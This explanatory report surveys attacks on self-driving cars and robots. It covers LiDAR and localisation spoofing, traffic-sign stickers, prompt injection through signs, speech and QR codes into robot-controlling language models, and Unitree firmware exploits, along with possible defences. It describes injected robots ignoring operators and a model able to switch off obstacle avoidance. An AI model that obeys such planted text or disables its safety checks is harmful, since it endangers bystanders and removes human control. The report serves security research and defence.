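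Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second and the ghost appears 25 metres ahead, in the next lane, 3.5 metres to one side. The ghost does not move along the road but drifts towards the car's lane at 1 metre a second. The car would reach it in 2.5 seconds, when the ghost would be only 1 metre off the car's centre line. Two vehicles 1.8 metres wide would overlap at that distance, so the planner has reason to brake while the ghost is still 25 metres away.

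Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider the longer route achievable with existing techniques, but the graph shows their reasoning about what an attack needs, not the results of a test on a car. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen other specialists each reviewed the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with how the graphs handle uncertainty. The ratings for precision and continuity are coarse, and a graph does not give the probability that its conditions will hold on a given day.

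### What the graphs imply about feasibility

Zhang, Luo and colleagues draw eight findings from the 121 papers, and the most consequential concerns sensor fusion. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect the person. Yet researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with fusion, so the other 55 may or may not work against one. Fusion doesn't guarantee safety, since researchers have built objects that fool a camera and a LiDAR together, and have placed false LiDAR points where the system gives the LiDAR more weight than the camera.

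Attacks tend to be less precise outside the laboratory. Weather, lighting and occlusion alter what the sensor receives, and an attacker rarely knows the victim's exact software. Some attacks also need several false frames in a row. If each frame has a 90 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, six in a row succeed only 53 per cent of the time. An error also has to be close to the vehicle to cause a crash, and close objects are the hardest to fake or hide because they return many LiDAR points and fill much of the camera's image.

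Researchers often test attacks on a simple chain of detection, tracking and prediction models, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues warn that real driving software has more components. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses a vulnerable neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and it may not predict the motion of stationary objects. One published attack uses objects around a parked car to cause a false prediction. It would therefore fail in Apollo, even if it deceived the detector.

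The surrounding scene matters most when the error affects planning indirectly. A ghost obstacle straight ahead calls for braking on almost any road, but a missed traffic sign, a slow detector or a wrong prediction leads to a crash only if other vehicles are in the wrong place. The attacker must therefore find or arrange such a scene.

The remaining two findings favour the attacker. Tracking and prediction can amplify a small error, as they do for the distant ghost, but only if the attacker controls the error precisely and continuously. Localisation errors also spread to detection, prediction and planning, which all depend on the vehicle's estimate of its own position.

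Zhang, Luo and colleagues used the graphs to find twelve attacks that researchers had barely explored, and tried three of them on recorded driving data. In the first, they switched the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the original track, and the new one was too short for the predictor to use, so the vehicle had no predicted path. When they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a detector that combines LiDAR and camera data missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In the third trial, an error of less than a metre in the car's own position made another vehicle appear about to accelerate towards the car. The researchers put these errors directly into the data, so the trials show that the software can fail in these ways but not that an attacker could cause the errors on a road.

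The survey excludes end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands, and systems that use foundation models (large general-purpose models). These may have no separate tracker or predictor, so the rules about what each step filters or amplifies don't apply. Such a network might react to a ghost that appears in a single frame or might have learned to ignore it, and the graph doesn't show which.

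### A laser attack at road speed

Before 2025, researchers had attacked a moving car's LiDAR from a fixed position only at speeds up to about walking pace. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested whether such attacks still work at road speed. They placed their device 2 metres from the lane on a straight, flat private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards the device at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. They tried to hide a pedestrian who stood 10 metres from the device and, for safety, 2 metres to the side of the lane.

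The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device. Aiming at that range is difficult, since an error of one degree moves the beam by 1.7 metres at 100 metres. Earlier researchers had looked for the LiDAR with an ordinary camera, but this failed at 10 metres when Sato and colleagues tried it. Sato and colleagues instead located the sensor by its infrared light, and used a wider beam that tolerated small errors. Their device turned only from side to side, so they had to know the LiDAR's height in advance.

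The attack flooded a newer-generation LiDAR with laser pulses. At every speed, the detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A car that took half a second to react would travel another 8 metres before braking, so it could not stop in time if it first detected a person at 20 metres. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 metres, so the laser accounts for the misses at that range.

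The results were weaker against a LiDAR with pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether a returning pulse is its own. Sato and colleagues used a variant that fires rapidly only while the sensor is facing the pedestrian, which keeps the laser from overheating. At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded every time beyond 40 metres, but only 50 per cent of the time at 20 to 30 metres. The detector found the pedestrian only 49 per cent of the time at 20 to 30 metres even without an attack, so the laser may have had no effect at that range.

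Sato and colleagues tested a small self-driving development vehicle running Autoware, the open-source system, with an inflatable model the size of an SUV in its path. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of the model. Under attack, it drove into the model at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, they injected a ghost wall in front of the vehicle as it travelled at 15 km/h, and it stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

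The high-speed tests used a human driver, and the self-driving tests were slow. Sato and colleagues argue that a fast self-driving vehicle would very likely crash too. This is plausible, because the attack hid the pedestrian about as reliably at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h. But the Autoware vehicle had an older LiDAR and no second kind of sensor to check for obstacles, and its detector simply grouped nearby points. A camera might well have detected the model car. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences.

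Sato and colleagues estimate the cost at about $2,300 for the device and roughly $10,000 for supporting laboratory equipment, plus considerable engineering work. They see no major technical obstacle to using the device on a public road. Before publication, they informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate.

### Wrong about its own position

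A vehicle can also act dangerously while it detects every object correctly, if it is wrong about where it is. Many vehicles find their position by scan matching, in which software compares each new LiDAR scan with a map or with earlier scans. It looks for the rotation R and the shift t that bring the new points pᵢ closest to the stored points qᵢ:

best R and t = those that minimise Σᵢ ‖Rpᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

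Losing a few scan points at random does little harm, because the rest still determine the vehicle's position. Some surroundings, such as a long, plain corridor, provide less information. The walls determine the vehicle's sideways position very well, but the scan looks almost the same from a metre further along. A doorway or pillar may be the only feature that shows how far along the corridor the vehicle is, so hiding or altering it can shift the whole position estimate.

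*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) scores places along a route by how vulnerable simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) is to spoofing there. The score is high where the points that matter most for estimating position lie in one direction, within reach of a single laser. In simulation, removal attacks caused an average position error of 1.1 metres from a randomly chosen spot and 14.1 metres from a spot chosen with the score.

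In outdoor tests on a ground vehicle, removing LiDAR points shifted the estimated position by 4.2 to 8.4 metres, depending on which of three localisation programs the researchers used. Injecting a false wall shifted it by 2.8 to 4.8 metres. An error of 0.29 metres is enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road. Simulations had suggested that injection would be the stronger attack, but in practice the researchers could place false points in only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. This difference is a good reason to distrust success rates from simulation alone.

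This attack assumes a vehicle on a fixed, known route, such as an automated bus, that finds its position by LiDAR alone. The outdoor test also limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, which left it fewer landmarks. Nagata and colleagues measured errors in the estimated path but did not test whether those errors would steer the vehicle out of its lane.

The earlier attacks were less effective in streets and rooms with many walls and corners. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata and colleagues overcame this with a false wall that moves towards and away from the sensor. The movement repeatedly pulls the position estimate off course, whereas a stationary false wall causes only small errors because it changes little between scans. If the wall moves too far between scans, the software will reject the match as an outlier.

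In simulations that placed the attacker at 100 different spots along each of three recorded courses, the moving wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 per cent of trials, compared with 22.8 per cent for a stationary one. In indoor trials with real equipment, the attack succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time on three programs, including ones that combine LiDAR with an IMU. That figure comes from running each program 100 times on the same recorded data with different random starting values, so it reflects how consistently the software failed on that data, not how often a new attack would succeed.

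*SLAMSpoof* had suggested adding an IMU as a defence, but merging its data with the LiDAR's into one estimate evidently wasn't enough. Comparing the two worked better in simulation, where a program prevented most of the drift by switching to motion sensors whenever the LiDAR position disagreed with them. *D-SLAMSpoof* also depends on knowing the LiDAR's scan pattern, and random pulse timing in newer sensors may defeat the attack.

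### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Outside researchers usually can't inspect the software in a commercial car, but they can rent the car and test it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 whose cameras read road signs and display them to the driver. They reproduced three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from recognition software. They designed the sticker patterns using publicly available recognition models, since an attacker would not have the manufacturer's.

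The original papers had reported that such patterns fooled unfamiliar models 51.6 per cent of the time on average, but on the commercial cars the figure was 6.67 per cent. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car, 28 failed in every run. The other two, both on the same car, hid a stop sign in all three runs, but the same attacks did not work on that car's recognition of speed limits.

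Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs that they had already recognised. To check, they showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still displayed the sign at the right place. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. To make a false sign appear, one success is enough. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, then

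chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time, while the false sign appears 97 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to one published hiding attack, its success rate fell from 56.8 per cent to 6.6 per cent, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the recognition model.

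Whether a car stores signs can't fully explain the results. The stickers fooled only one car model, which did store signs, and every attack failed on the only model that didn't. Differences between the manufacturers' recognition models probably matter at least as much.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at only about 8 km/h. A car that can read a sign from 30 metres away and needs a second to store it has about 13 chances to do so at that speed, but only about two at 48 km/h. By the formula above, an attack with a 90 per cent success rate at each chance would hide the sign 25 per cent of the time at the lower speed and 81 per cent at the higher one. The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, although their analysis suggests that false signs are more dangerous. They judged success by what the car displayed, so the experiment did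 not measure whether a car would brake or run through a junction.

### How realistic are these attacks?

One reason to take these attacks seriously is that they have improved quickly. Within a few years, laser attacks went from working on cars moving at walking pace 10 metres away to working on cars moving at 60 km/h 110 metres away. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports that altered signs consistently fooled the recognition system of a commercial car in real driving conditions.

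Average success rates can also understate the danger, because an attacker chooses the place, the weather and the target. Two of the stickers worked every time on one of the four models, even though the success rate across all four was 6.67 per cent. An attacker who wants to cause sudden braking may need only a few successful frames.

Sceptics can reply that no experiment described here combined a commercial self-driving system, several kinds of sensor and road speed. Each published success left out at least one of these, and the missing element might have stopped the attack. Fusion is the clearest example, with 4 tests out of 59, but Apollo's treatment of stationary objects shows that an ordinary engineering choice can also be enough to stop an attack. When Wang and colleagues moved three promising attacks from public models to real products, most of the effect disappeared. *The Next Frontier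 in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) also finds that the field lacks a comprehensive evaluation of attacks on one or several sensors in changing, real-world conditions.

The two positions are closer than they look, and Takami Sato and Qi Alfred Chen worked on evidence for both, in the roadside laser study and the traffic-sign study. The two sides disagree mainly about what to assume about systems that nobody has tested in public. Security engineers tend to assume that a determined attacker will adapt to sensor fusion, while sceptics want to see it done first. Manufacturers could test their own vehicles, but they have little reason to publish the results. One manufacturer's request for more time suggests that it took the laser attack seriously, not that the attack worked on its cars.

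The evidence that sensor attacks can cause dangerous behavior is strongest for slow robots and shuttles that follow a fixed route and depend on one older LiDAR. Their makers should treat these attacks as practical. For robotaxis with cameras, radar and newer LiDARs, the published work is good reason to test, but it can't be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed. The easiest kind of deception also depends on the sensor. If a car stores the traffic signs it detects, showing it a false sign is easier than hiding a real one, whereas newer LiDARs randomize the timing of their pulses, which makes creating a false object harder than hiding a real one.

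## Can things a camera sees or a microphone hears act as commands to the model?

A printed sign or a spoken sentence can change a robot's destination if the model that plans the route treats the words as an order. A forged LiDAR echo, by contrast, may make the robot brake but leaves its destination unchanged. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for placing text, speech or images in a model's input so that the model treats them as instructions. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) calls it "environmental indirect prompt injection" when the words are on a sign, poster or other object in the scene.

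### How a sign gets into the plan

Suppose that the delivery robot is taking a meal to a house at the end of a street, and someone has put up a sign telling robots to turn back. The robot photographs the street, and its software sends the image to the model with the maker's standing rules and the delivery order. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, write this step as

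f((p, u), v) → A

where p is the standing rules, u the user's instruction, v the image and A the resulting plan. The formula keeps the order and the image apart, but the model combines them. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the inside of such a model as

output = f_language(f_vision(image), f_text(prompt))

The vision part turns the image into lists of numbers, and the text part does the same with the prompt. The language part processes both together, so it receives the words on the sign along with the customer's order, with no reliable mark of who wrote them.

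When the model then generates a plan, it may replace "continue to the house" with "turn round", because its training data contain many cases in which a sign was a good reason to change course. The planner works out a smooth turn and the motors carry it out. The obstacle checks pass because turning round on an empty pavement is an ordinary movement.

Some models have a great deal of control over a robot. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To-Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a demonstration in which engineers gave written chores to Gemini Robotics, a Google DeepMind model for robots. The model found the relevant objects in images from Spot, a four-legged robot, and sent the commands a human operator would otherwise have sent from a tablet. A sign that misleads such a model therefore has the same effect as misleading the operator.

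Speech can enter in the same way once a program transcribes it into the prompt, and so can sensor logs. If the software describes LiDAR readings to the model in words, a forged echo reaches the model as a statement from the robot's own system. A log may also contain text that a stranger chose, such as the name of a nearby Wi-Fi network. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports a similar case without a sensor, in which researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations. When the user asked Gemini to summarize the calendar and then thanked it, Gemini opened windows or turned off lights.

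An instruction injected through a sign can keep affecting a model after the sign is gone. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI* that false entries in a robot's long-term memory can cause it to repeat unsafe behaviour.

### Printed signs that redirect vehicles and drones

Burbano and colleagues looked for signs that would work from many viewpoints. They assumed that the attacker could query the target model and knew its task and standing prompt, but could not see its internal parameters. A second language model proposed short phrases and improved them according to how the target responded. An optimiser then chose the phrase and colours, together written π, that succeeded on the most images:

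maximise over π: the number of images i for which f(prompt, imageᵢ with sign π) = the attacker's chosen output

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model produced that output. The first three rows come from images that the optimiser had not used, with the signs added digitally.

| Task | Setting | GPT-4o: no sign / sign | InternVL2.5: no sign / sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof for an emergency landing | Simulated images | 0 / 71.4 | 21.9 / 52.2 |
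| Find a particular police car from a drone | Simulated images | 0 / 91.0 | 15.0 / 66.5 |
| Choose a driving action | Images from a driving dataset | 2.1 / 81.9 | 33.1 / 51.3 |
| Stop for an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | Small physical robot car | 4.3 / 87.8 | 17.4 / 54.3 |
| Stop for an obstacle, sign at the side | Small physical robot car | 4.3 / 92.5 | 17.4 / 42.1 |

In the physical test, a second robot car blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers printed the signs, photographed them through the car's camera in different light and positions, and recorded whether the model output a command to proceed. The rates count these dangerous commands, not collisions. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that held the signs. A sign with harmless words would have been a better comparison because it would have isolated the effect of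 the message. GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the message mattered. One explanation included a warning that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

The drone flew only in simulation. In tests of the whole landing, it chose the safer of two roofs in every run without a sign, but the hazardous one in 92 per cent of runs with a sign.

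Wording mattered more than appearance, but the attack worked best with both. In the landing task with GPT-4o, good wording in plain colours succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time, while poor wording in optimised colours succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time. Combining good wording and optimised colours raised the rate to 72.8 per cent on the images used to design the sign. An attacker who simply holds up an order may well fail, as Burbano and colleagues found in their first attempts.

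These tasks also gave the model few instructions that could conflict with the sign. The driving model had to choose an action from what it saw, whereas a delivery robot already has an order to follow. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier work for this, and built their tests around conflicts between a user's instruction and words in the scene. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 250 image-editing cases and 100 cases of a robot handling objects. Some of the added text was helpful, such as a notice that a microwave was out of use, and some was misleading.

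The models read the text well, but the rate at which they acted on it was often below 10 per cent, so they also ignored useful warnings. Models with better spatial perception responded more, but they followed misleading text more readily than helpful text. Chang and colleagues counted an injection as successful when the new plan resembled the injected goal more than the user's, so a successful injection changed the plan but did not necessarily make it dangerous.

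### Robot dogs at two conferences

A team called BT6 tested injection on a complete machine and presented the results at Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference. According to the Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), the team used a Unitree Go2 robot dog controlled by two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that reasons about a robot's surroundings. The team attacked only through the dog's camera and microphone, without using stolen passwords or altered firmware.

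In the audio test, people spoke phrases near the robot, and the team compared its behaviour before, during and after. The speech became part of the model's context and could lead it to choose more aggressive behaviour. In a visual test, a QR code contained an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump. Antipov reports that the robot dog's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. His headline says the dog attacked a person, but his text does not describe an attack. He gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible on a physical robot but not how reliable it is.

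BT6 also said that after the first bad movement, the robot can start taking orders from context supplied by the attacker instead of from the operator. It may then ignore, delay or reinterpret what the operator says next, so an operator who notices the problem may be unable to correct it by talking to the robot.

The security company VicOne gave a similar demonstration at a Taiwanese conference in 2026 (iThome, *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*). Its researchers had trained a vision-language-action model to make a robot dog take a fighting stance when it saw a picture of a boxer and form a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When they placed a flyer with bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists. A model with so few trained responses might pick the wrong one for any unfamiliar image, so showing that the words were responsible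 would require a test in which the same flyer with harmless text did not make the dog raise its fists. VicOne also sells robot security, and a stage demonstration is weaker evidence than a series of trials.

### Words that people can read and patterns that they can't

Passers-by can read a printed command and remove it, but they may not know the language. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on the driving model that Burbano and colleagues tested. People can see a QR code but need a phone to read it. Ultrasound or a laser can deliver ordinary speech to a microphone without anyone hearing it.

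A perturbation contains no message at all. The attacker calculates a small change δ to the image that brings the model's output as close as possible to a chosen plan A*:

minimise over δ: L(f(prompt, image + δ), A*), with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j

Here L measures the distance from the attacker's plan, and ε is small enough that a person sees no difference. The attacker needs the internal parameters of the model, or of a similar one, to find δ efficiently. Chang and colleagues found their models severely vulnerable to such noise. This noise is more dangerous to a system that accepts image files than to a robot on the pavement, because an attacker in the street can't set each pixel and changes in light can overwhelm the effect.

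An adversarial patch is a more practical version for the street. The attacker prints a strong pattern on a small area and optimises it over many distances and angles. People can see the patch, but it looks like abstract decoration. Against a vision-language-action model, the attacker can aim at the movement itself:

minimise over patch q: the average over viewpoints t of L(π(image with q seen from t, instruction), a*)

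where π is the model and a* the movement the attacker wants. Models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA generate movements as tokens, much as a language model generates words, so a patch can make the wrong token the most likely one. The FreezeVLA images, which made a robot's model output its stop signal, exploited the same direct route from pixels to movement.

Ma and colleagues warn that changes to the physical scene can keep working across models, tasks and software updates. Burbano and colleagues are more doubtful about patches, at least against systems that issue commands in words, because size, perspective and context all limit them. Most of the laboratory success disappeared in the sticker tests on commercial cars, which is another reason to judge patches by trials on moving machines.

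Randomised smoothing may not protect a model against commands written on signs. This defence runs the model on many copies of an image with random noise added and combines the results, so that a sufficiently small perturbation can't change the outcome. But a sign remains legible in all the copies, and the model may follow it every time.

### Why recognising the speaker isn't enough

Speaker recognition compares a voice with a stored recording of an authorised person. It can stop a stranger from giving orders to a home assistant, but it can't check a printed sign. Burbano and colleagues object more broadly that authentication assumes a known group of people who may give instructions. That holds in a household but not on a public street, where a robot may need to act on what strangers tell it. A road worker may have a good reason to send it another way, and a passer-by's shout may be the only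 warning of a falling branch.

Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a voice matching an authorised operator's may be a clone. One way to check a recording is to look for traces of the electricity grid's hum, but this takes 15 to 20 seconds of signal. That delay may be acceptable before a change of destination, but it is far too long for an order to stop.

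### What can keep sensor text from becoming an order?

There is some evidence that better training helps. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* reports that Gemini 4 Argon achieved 99.5 per cent jailbreak resistance in results that Google released in November 2026. But a jailbreak gets a model to break its safety rules, and a delivery robot can obey a sign that sends it home without breaking any. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Antipov's *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (2026), also from November, reports that even the most cautious of five AI systems in RoboSpoof could not fully resist visual tricks.

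Developers can label text from the camera or microphone as untrusted and tell the model not to obey it. This adds little computation, but the label is only more text in the same input, so the model may not follow it. A strict version also makes the robot ignore real warnings. Chang and colleagues found that six existing defences badly reduced the models' use of helpful signs. Their alternative separates perception from decision-making and has a neutral component judge whether each visual cue is reliable. It preserved more than 95 per cent of helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 per cent. They also report that the defence transferred from simulation to a physical system. However, it adds computation and delay to every decision, and an attacker who knows about the neutral component can write signs designed to pass its check.

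A stricter design accepts commands only through a separate channel. Only the customer's authenticated app could set the delivery robot's destination, while signs could make it slow down, stop or look again. The "turn back" sign would then fail to redirect the robot even if the model treated it as genuine. But the robot could no longer follow a road worker's detour without help, and anyone could still stop it with a false warning. Support for this design comes more from reasoning about who should have authority over the robot than from trials with robots.

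Some systems already ask a person before taking a risky action. TMCnet's *Hackers Exploit Google Gemini to Hijack Smart Home Devices* reports that Google added user confirmations and filtering after the calendar attack. This shows that confirmation is practical in a home, but not how many attacks it stops. Confirmations also take time and attention. If 100 delivery robots each asked one question every ten minutes, their operator would get one every six seconds and might start approving them without looking. Hatami and colleagues add that fabricated audio or video can deceive the person who is meant to be the safeguard.

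The remaining defence is to limit what the model can do when it is fooled. *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk by Lynch and Harang (2025) of NVIDIA's AI security team, advises developers to assume that attackers can control the model and to limit the tools it can use. The advice applies to robots too, since Chaos Computer Club's *Skynet Starter Kit* describes a takeover of a humanoid robot that began with one spoken or typed sentence to its model.

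A separate program can also check each plan before the motors act. Feng and colleagues argue for such checks because text filters don't establish whether a movement is physically safe. One simple rule limits how fast a robot may approach a person:

approach speed ≤ k × (distance to person − minimum distance)

With k = 1 per second and a minimum distance of 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. It must stop at the minimum distance. A robot dog under this rule could not run up and jump on someone, even if its model read a command to do so from a QR code. The rule would cause some unnecessary stops in a crowd, and it relies on an accurate distance, which a forged LiDAR reading could corrupt. It also would not prevent a delivery robot from taking a meal to the wrong house. To prevent that, the program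 would have to compare the planned destination with the order.

Few tests have examined whether plan checks stop commands given through signs or speech. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes PROTEA, which looks for unsafe plans before a robot carries them out, but its developers designed it to counter triggers hidden inside the model. The model must also be unable to interfere with any such check. BT6 found a command in the Go2's software that turns off obstacle avoidance, and a model that can issue this command can remove the safeguard before the robot moves.

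## How are robots and edge devices taken over through their wireless links and cloud accounts?

A robot misled by a printed sign still runs its maker's software, so an obstacle check or a speed limit may still stop it. An attacker with root access (full control of the operating system) can turn off those safeguards. The best-documented attacks of this kind on commercial robots involve Unitree, a Chinese company that makes the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. Researchers published three sets of flaws in these robots between September 2025 and August 2026, and none of the attacks required fooling an AI model.

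As with the Go2 audit, researchers chose the robot partly for its price, according to Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). A rival's robots may have fewer known flaws simply because few people have taken them apart.

### UniPwn and the shared key

A new robot has no keyboard for entering its owner's Wi-Fi password, so the owner's phone sends the network's name and password over Bluetooth. This set-up, called provisioning, is difficult to secure because the robot must accept instructions from a phone it has never connected to before.

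*Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes UniPwn, an attack on Unitree robots over Bluetooth. The robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages, but they all used the same key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could write valid messages to all the others. Makris published the key in July 2025. To check whether a sender was authorised, the robots only looked for a fixed word, which was also the same on every robot.

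The most serious mistake came after this check. The set-up program inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a line of text, which the operating system then ran as a command with root privileges. Some punctuation marks end one command and start another, so an attacker could include their own command in the "password", a technique called command injection. In both command injection and prompt injection, a system treats data as instructions, but command injection can be reliably prevented. The program can reject unexpected characters, or pass the password in a form that the operating system never interprets as a command.

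The flaw affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) also lists the R1 humanoid. According to the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2025), all Unitree models use firmware derived from one codebase, which explains how both the dogs and the humanoids came to have the same flaw.

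Makris found the flaw in April 2025, and he and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May. By their account, Unitree replied in July that fixes would take "quarters or years" and then stopped answering. They published on 20 September, when the latest firmware was still vulnerable. Nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police in England, who were testing a Go2, and that they had ignored him.

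### The February 2026 flaws

The programs inside a robot exchange messages through middleware such as DDS (Data Distribution Service). A program publishes messages under a topic, such as camera images, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them. This lets engineers add a component without rewriting the others. But the middleware doesn't check who is publishing unless the maker turns on extra security features. If the topics are also reachable from the robot's network, an attacker's laptop on that network can publish to them too.

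*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how Laflamme and another researcher, Ruikai, used this to run their own program as root on a Go2. The robot can store and run short programs so that owners can teach it new actions. The service that handles these programs accepted them from anyone on the network and ran them as root. The researchers found the flaw two days after the robot arrived. They then tied their program to a button on the handheld controller, so that the program stayed on the robot and ran whenever somebody pressed the button.

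Unitree asked the researchers to repeat the attack on newer firmware, where it failed because the robot no longer exposed the topics. On the same day, the researchers found another way to reach the service. Unitree's Android app keeps ready-made actions in a database on the phone. The researchers altered one of these actions, the app sent it to the robot as usual, and the robot ran the hidden program. This attack is harder because the attacker has to change data on a phone that controls the robot. It worked because Unitree had hidden one route to the service but had not changed what the service would run.

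Unitree fixed the app flaw in February 2026 and tightened its review of scripts that users upload to its marketplace. Laflamme expects the open middleware to remain in the EDU versions, which Unitree sells for education and research, because of their purpose. People buy these robots to program them, but a robot can be programmable without accepting programs from strangers, for instance by requiring a key that only its owner holds.

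Outsiders can also recover the key material that protects Unitree's firmware updates, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026; a CVE number is a public identifier for a security flaw). They could then alter an update, and the robot would still accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026.

### UniBLEed

By the summer of 2026, the G1 had a better Bluetooth design, in which a phone needed the particular robot's key instead of one key shared by the whole fleet. The robot would send its key to any nearby device, but in an encrypted package that only Unitree's servers could open. The owner's app forwarded the package to the servers and received the key in return.

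In August 2026, Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack that broke this design. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his write-up at length. Unitree's servers decrypted the package for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether the account owned the robot. An attacker could stand near somebody else's G1, collect its package and have Unitree decrypt it, without having to break the encryption.

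The key let Laflamme use the robot's Wi-Fi settings. Another mistake, in how the set-up program wrote the Wi-Fi password to a file, let him make the robot join a network he controlled. To get root access, he used a memory error called a buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming text, and if it doesn't check the length, a longer text overwrites whatever is stored next to it. In the G1's Bluetooth program, the neighbouring data included a value that determined which instructions the program would run later. Laflamme overwrote that value to make the program run his own command as root.

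Operating systems make such attacks harder by loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. Laflamme learned the location through a separate flaw in the robot's chatbot service. The same flaw is also enough to give an attacker on the robot's network root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the weaknesses involved. The chatbot accepts uploaded files as background knowledge but didn't check their names properly, so an attacker could place a file in a folder from which another service runs programs. This didn't depend on how the language model processed the file. The middleware was reachable without a login, and any program on the robot could read one of its secret keys.

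The title of Laflamme's write-up, as given in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026), refers to "any" G1 within Bluetooth range. The confirmed scope is narrower, since VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists only the G1 EDU, with firmware up to version 1.5.2. Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, and *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that nobody had confirmed whether the flaws affect Unitree's other robots.

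### How far could an attack spread by itself?

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Researchers call a flaw wormable if a machine taken over through it can use the same flaw on others. Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn wormable because the attack needs only Bluetooth, which every infected robot has. They report no test in which one robot infected another. Laflamme ran such a test for UniBLEed, with two G1s in one room.

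Two robots can show that the step from one machine to the next works, but an outbreak depends on how often that step can be repeated. On average, each infected robot infects

R = n × p

others, where n is the number of vulnerable robots that come within range and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The infection grows while R is above 1. In a warehouse where each robot passes four others and half the attempts succeed, R is 2. A robot that works alone in a laboratory has an n of zero, however good the attack is. Laflamme's test shows that p can be above zero under favourable conditions. It provides no estimate of n, and most of these robots' owners probably have only one or two.

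The two attacks also differ in how a maker could stop an outbreak. UniPwn relied on a key that attackers already had, so the maker would have had to update the robots. UniBLEed had to get each new robot's key from Unitree's servers, so when Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, it broke Laflamme's demonstration everywhere at once, before he published. According to The Hacker News, the check does not stop an attacker whose account is linked to the target robot or who already has its key. Keys collected before July could therefore still be useful, at least on robots with the old firmware.

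### What the G1 sent to outside servers

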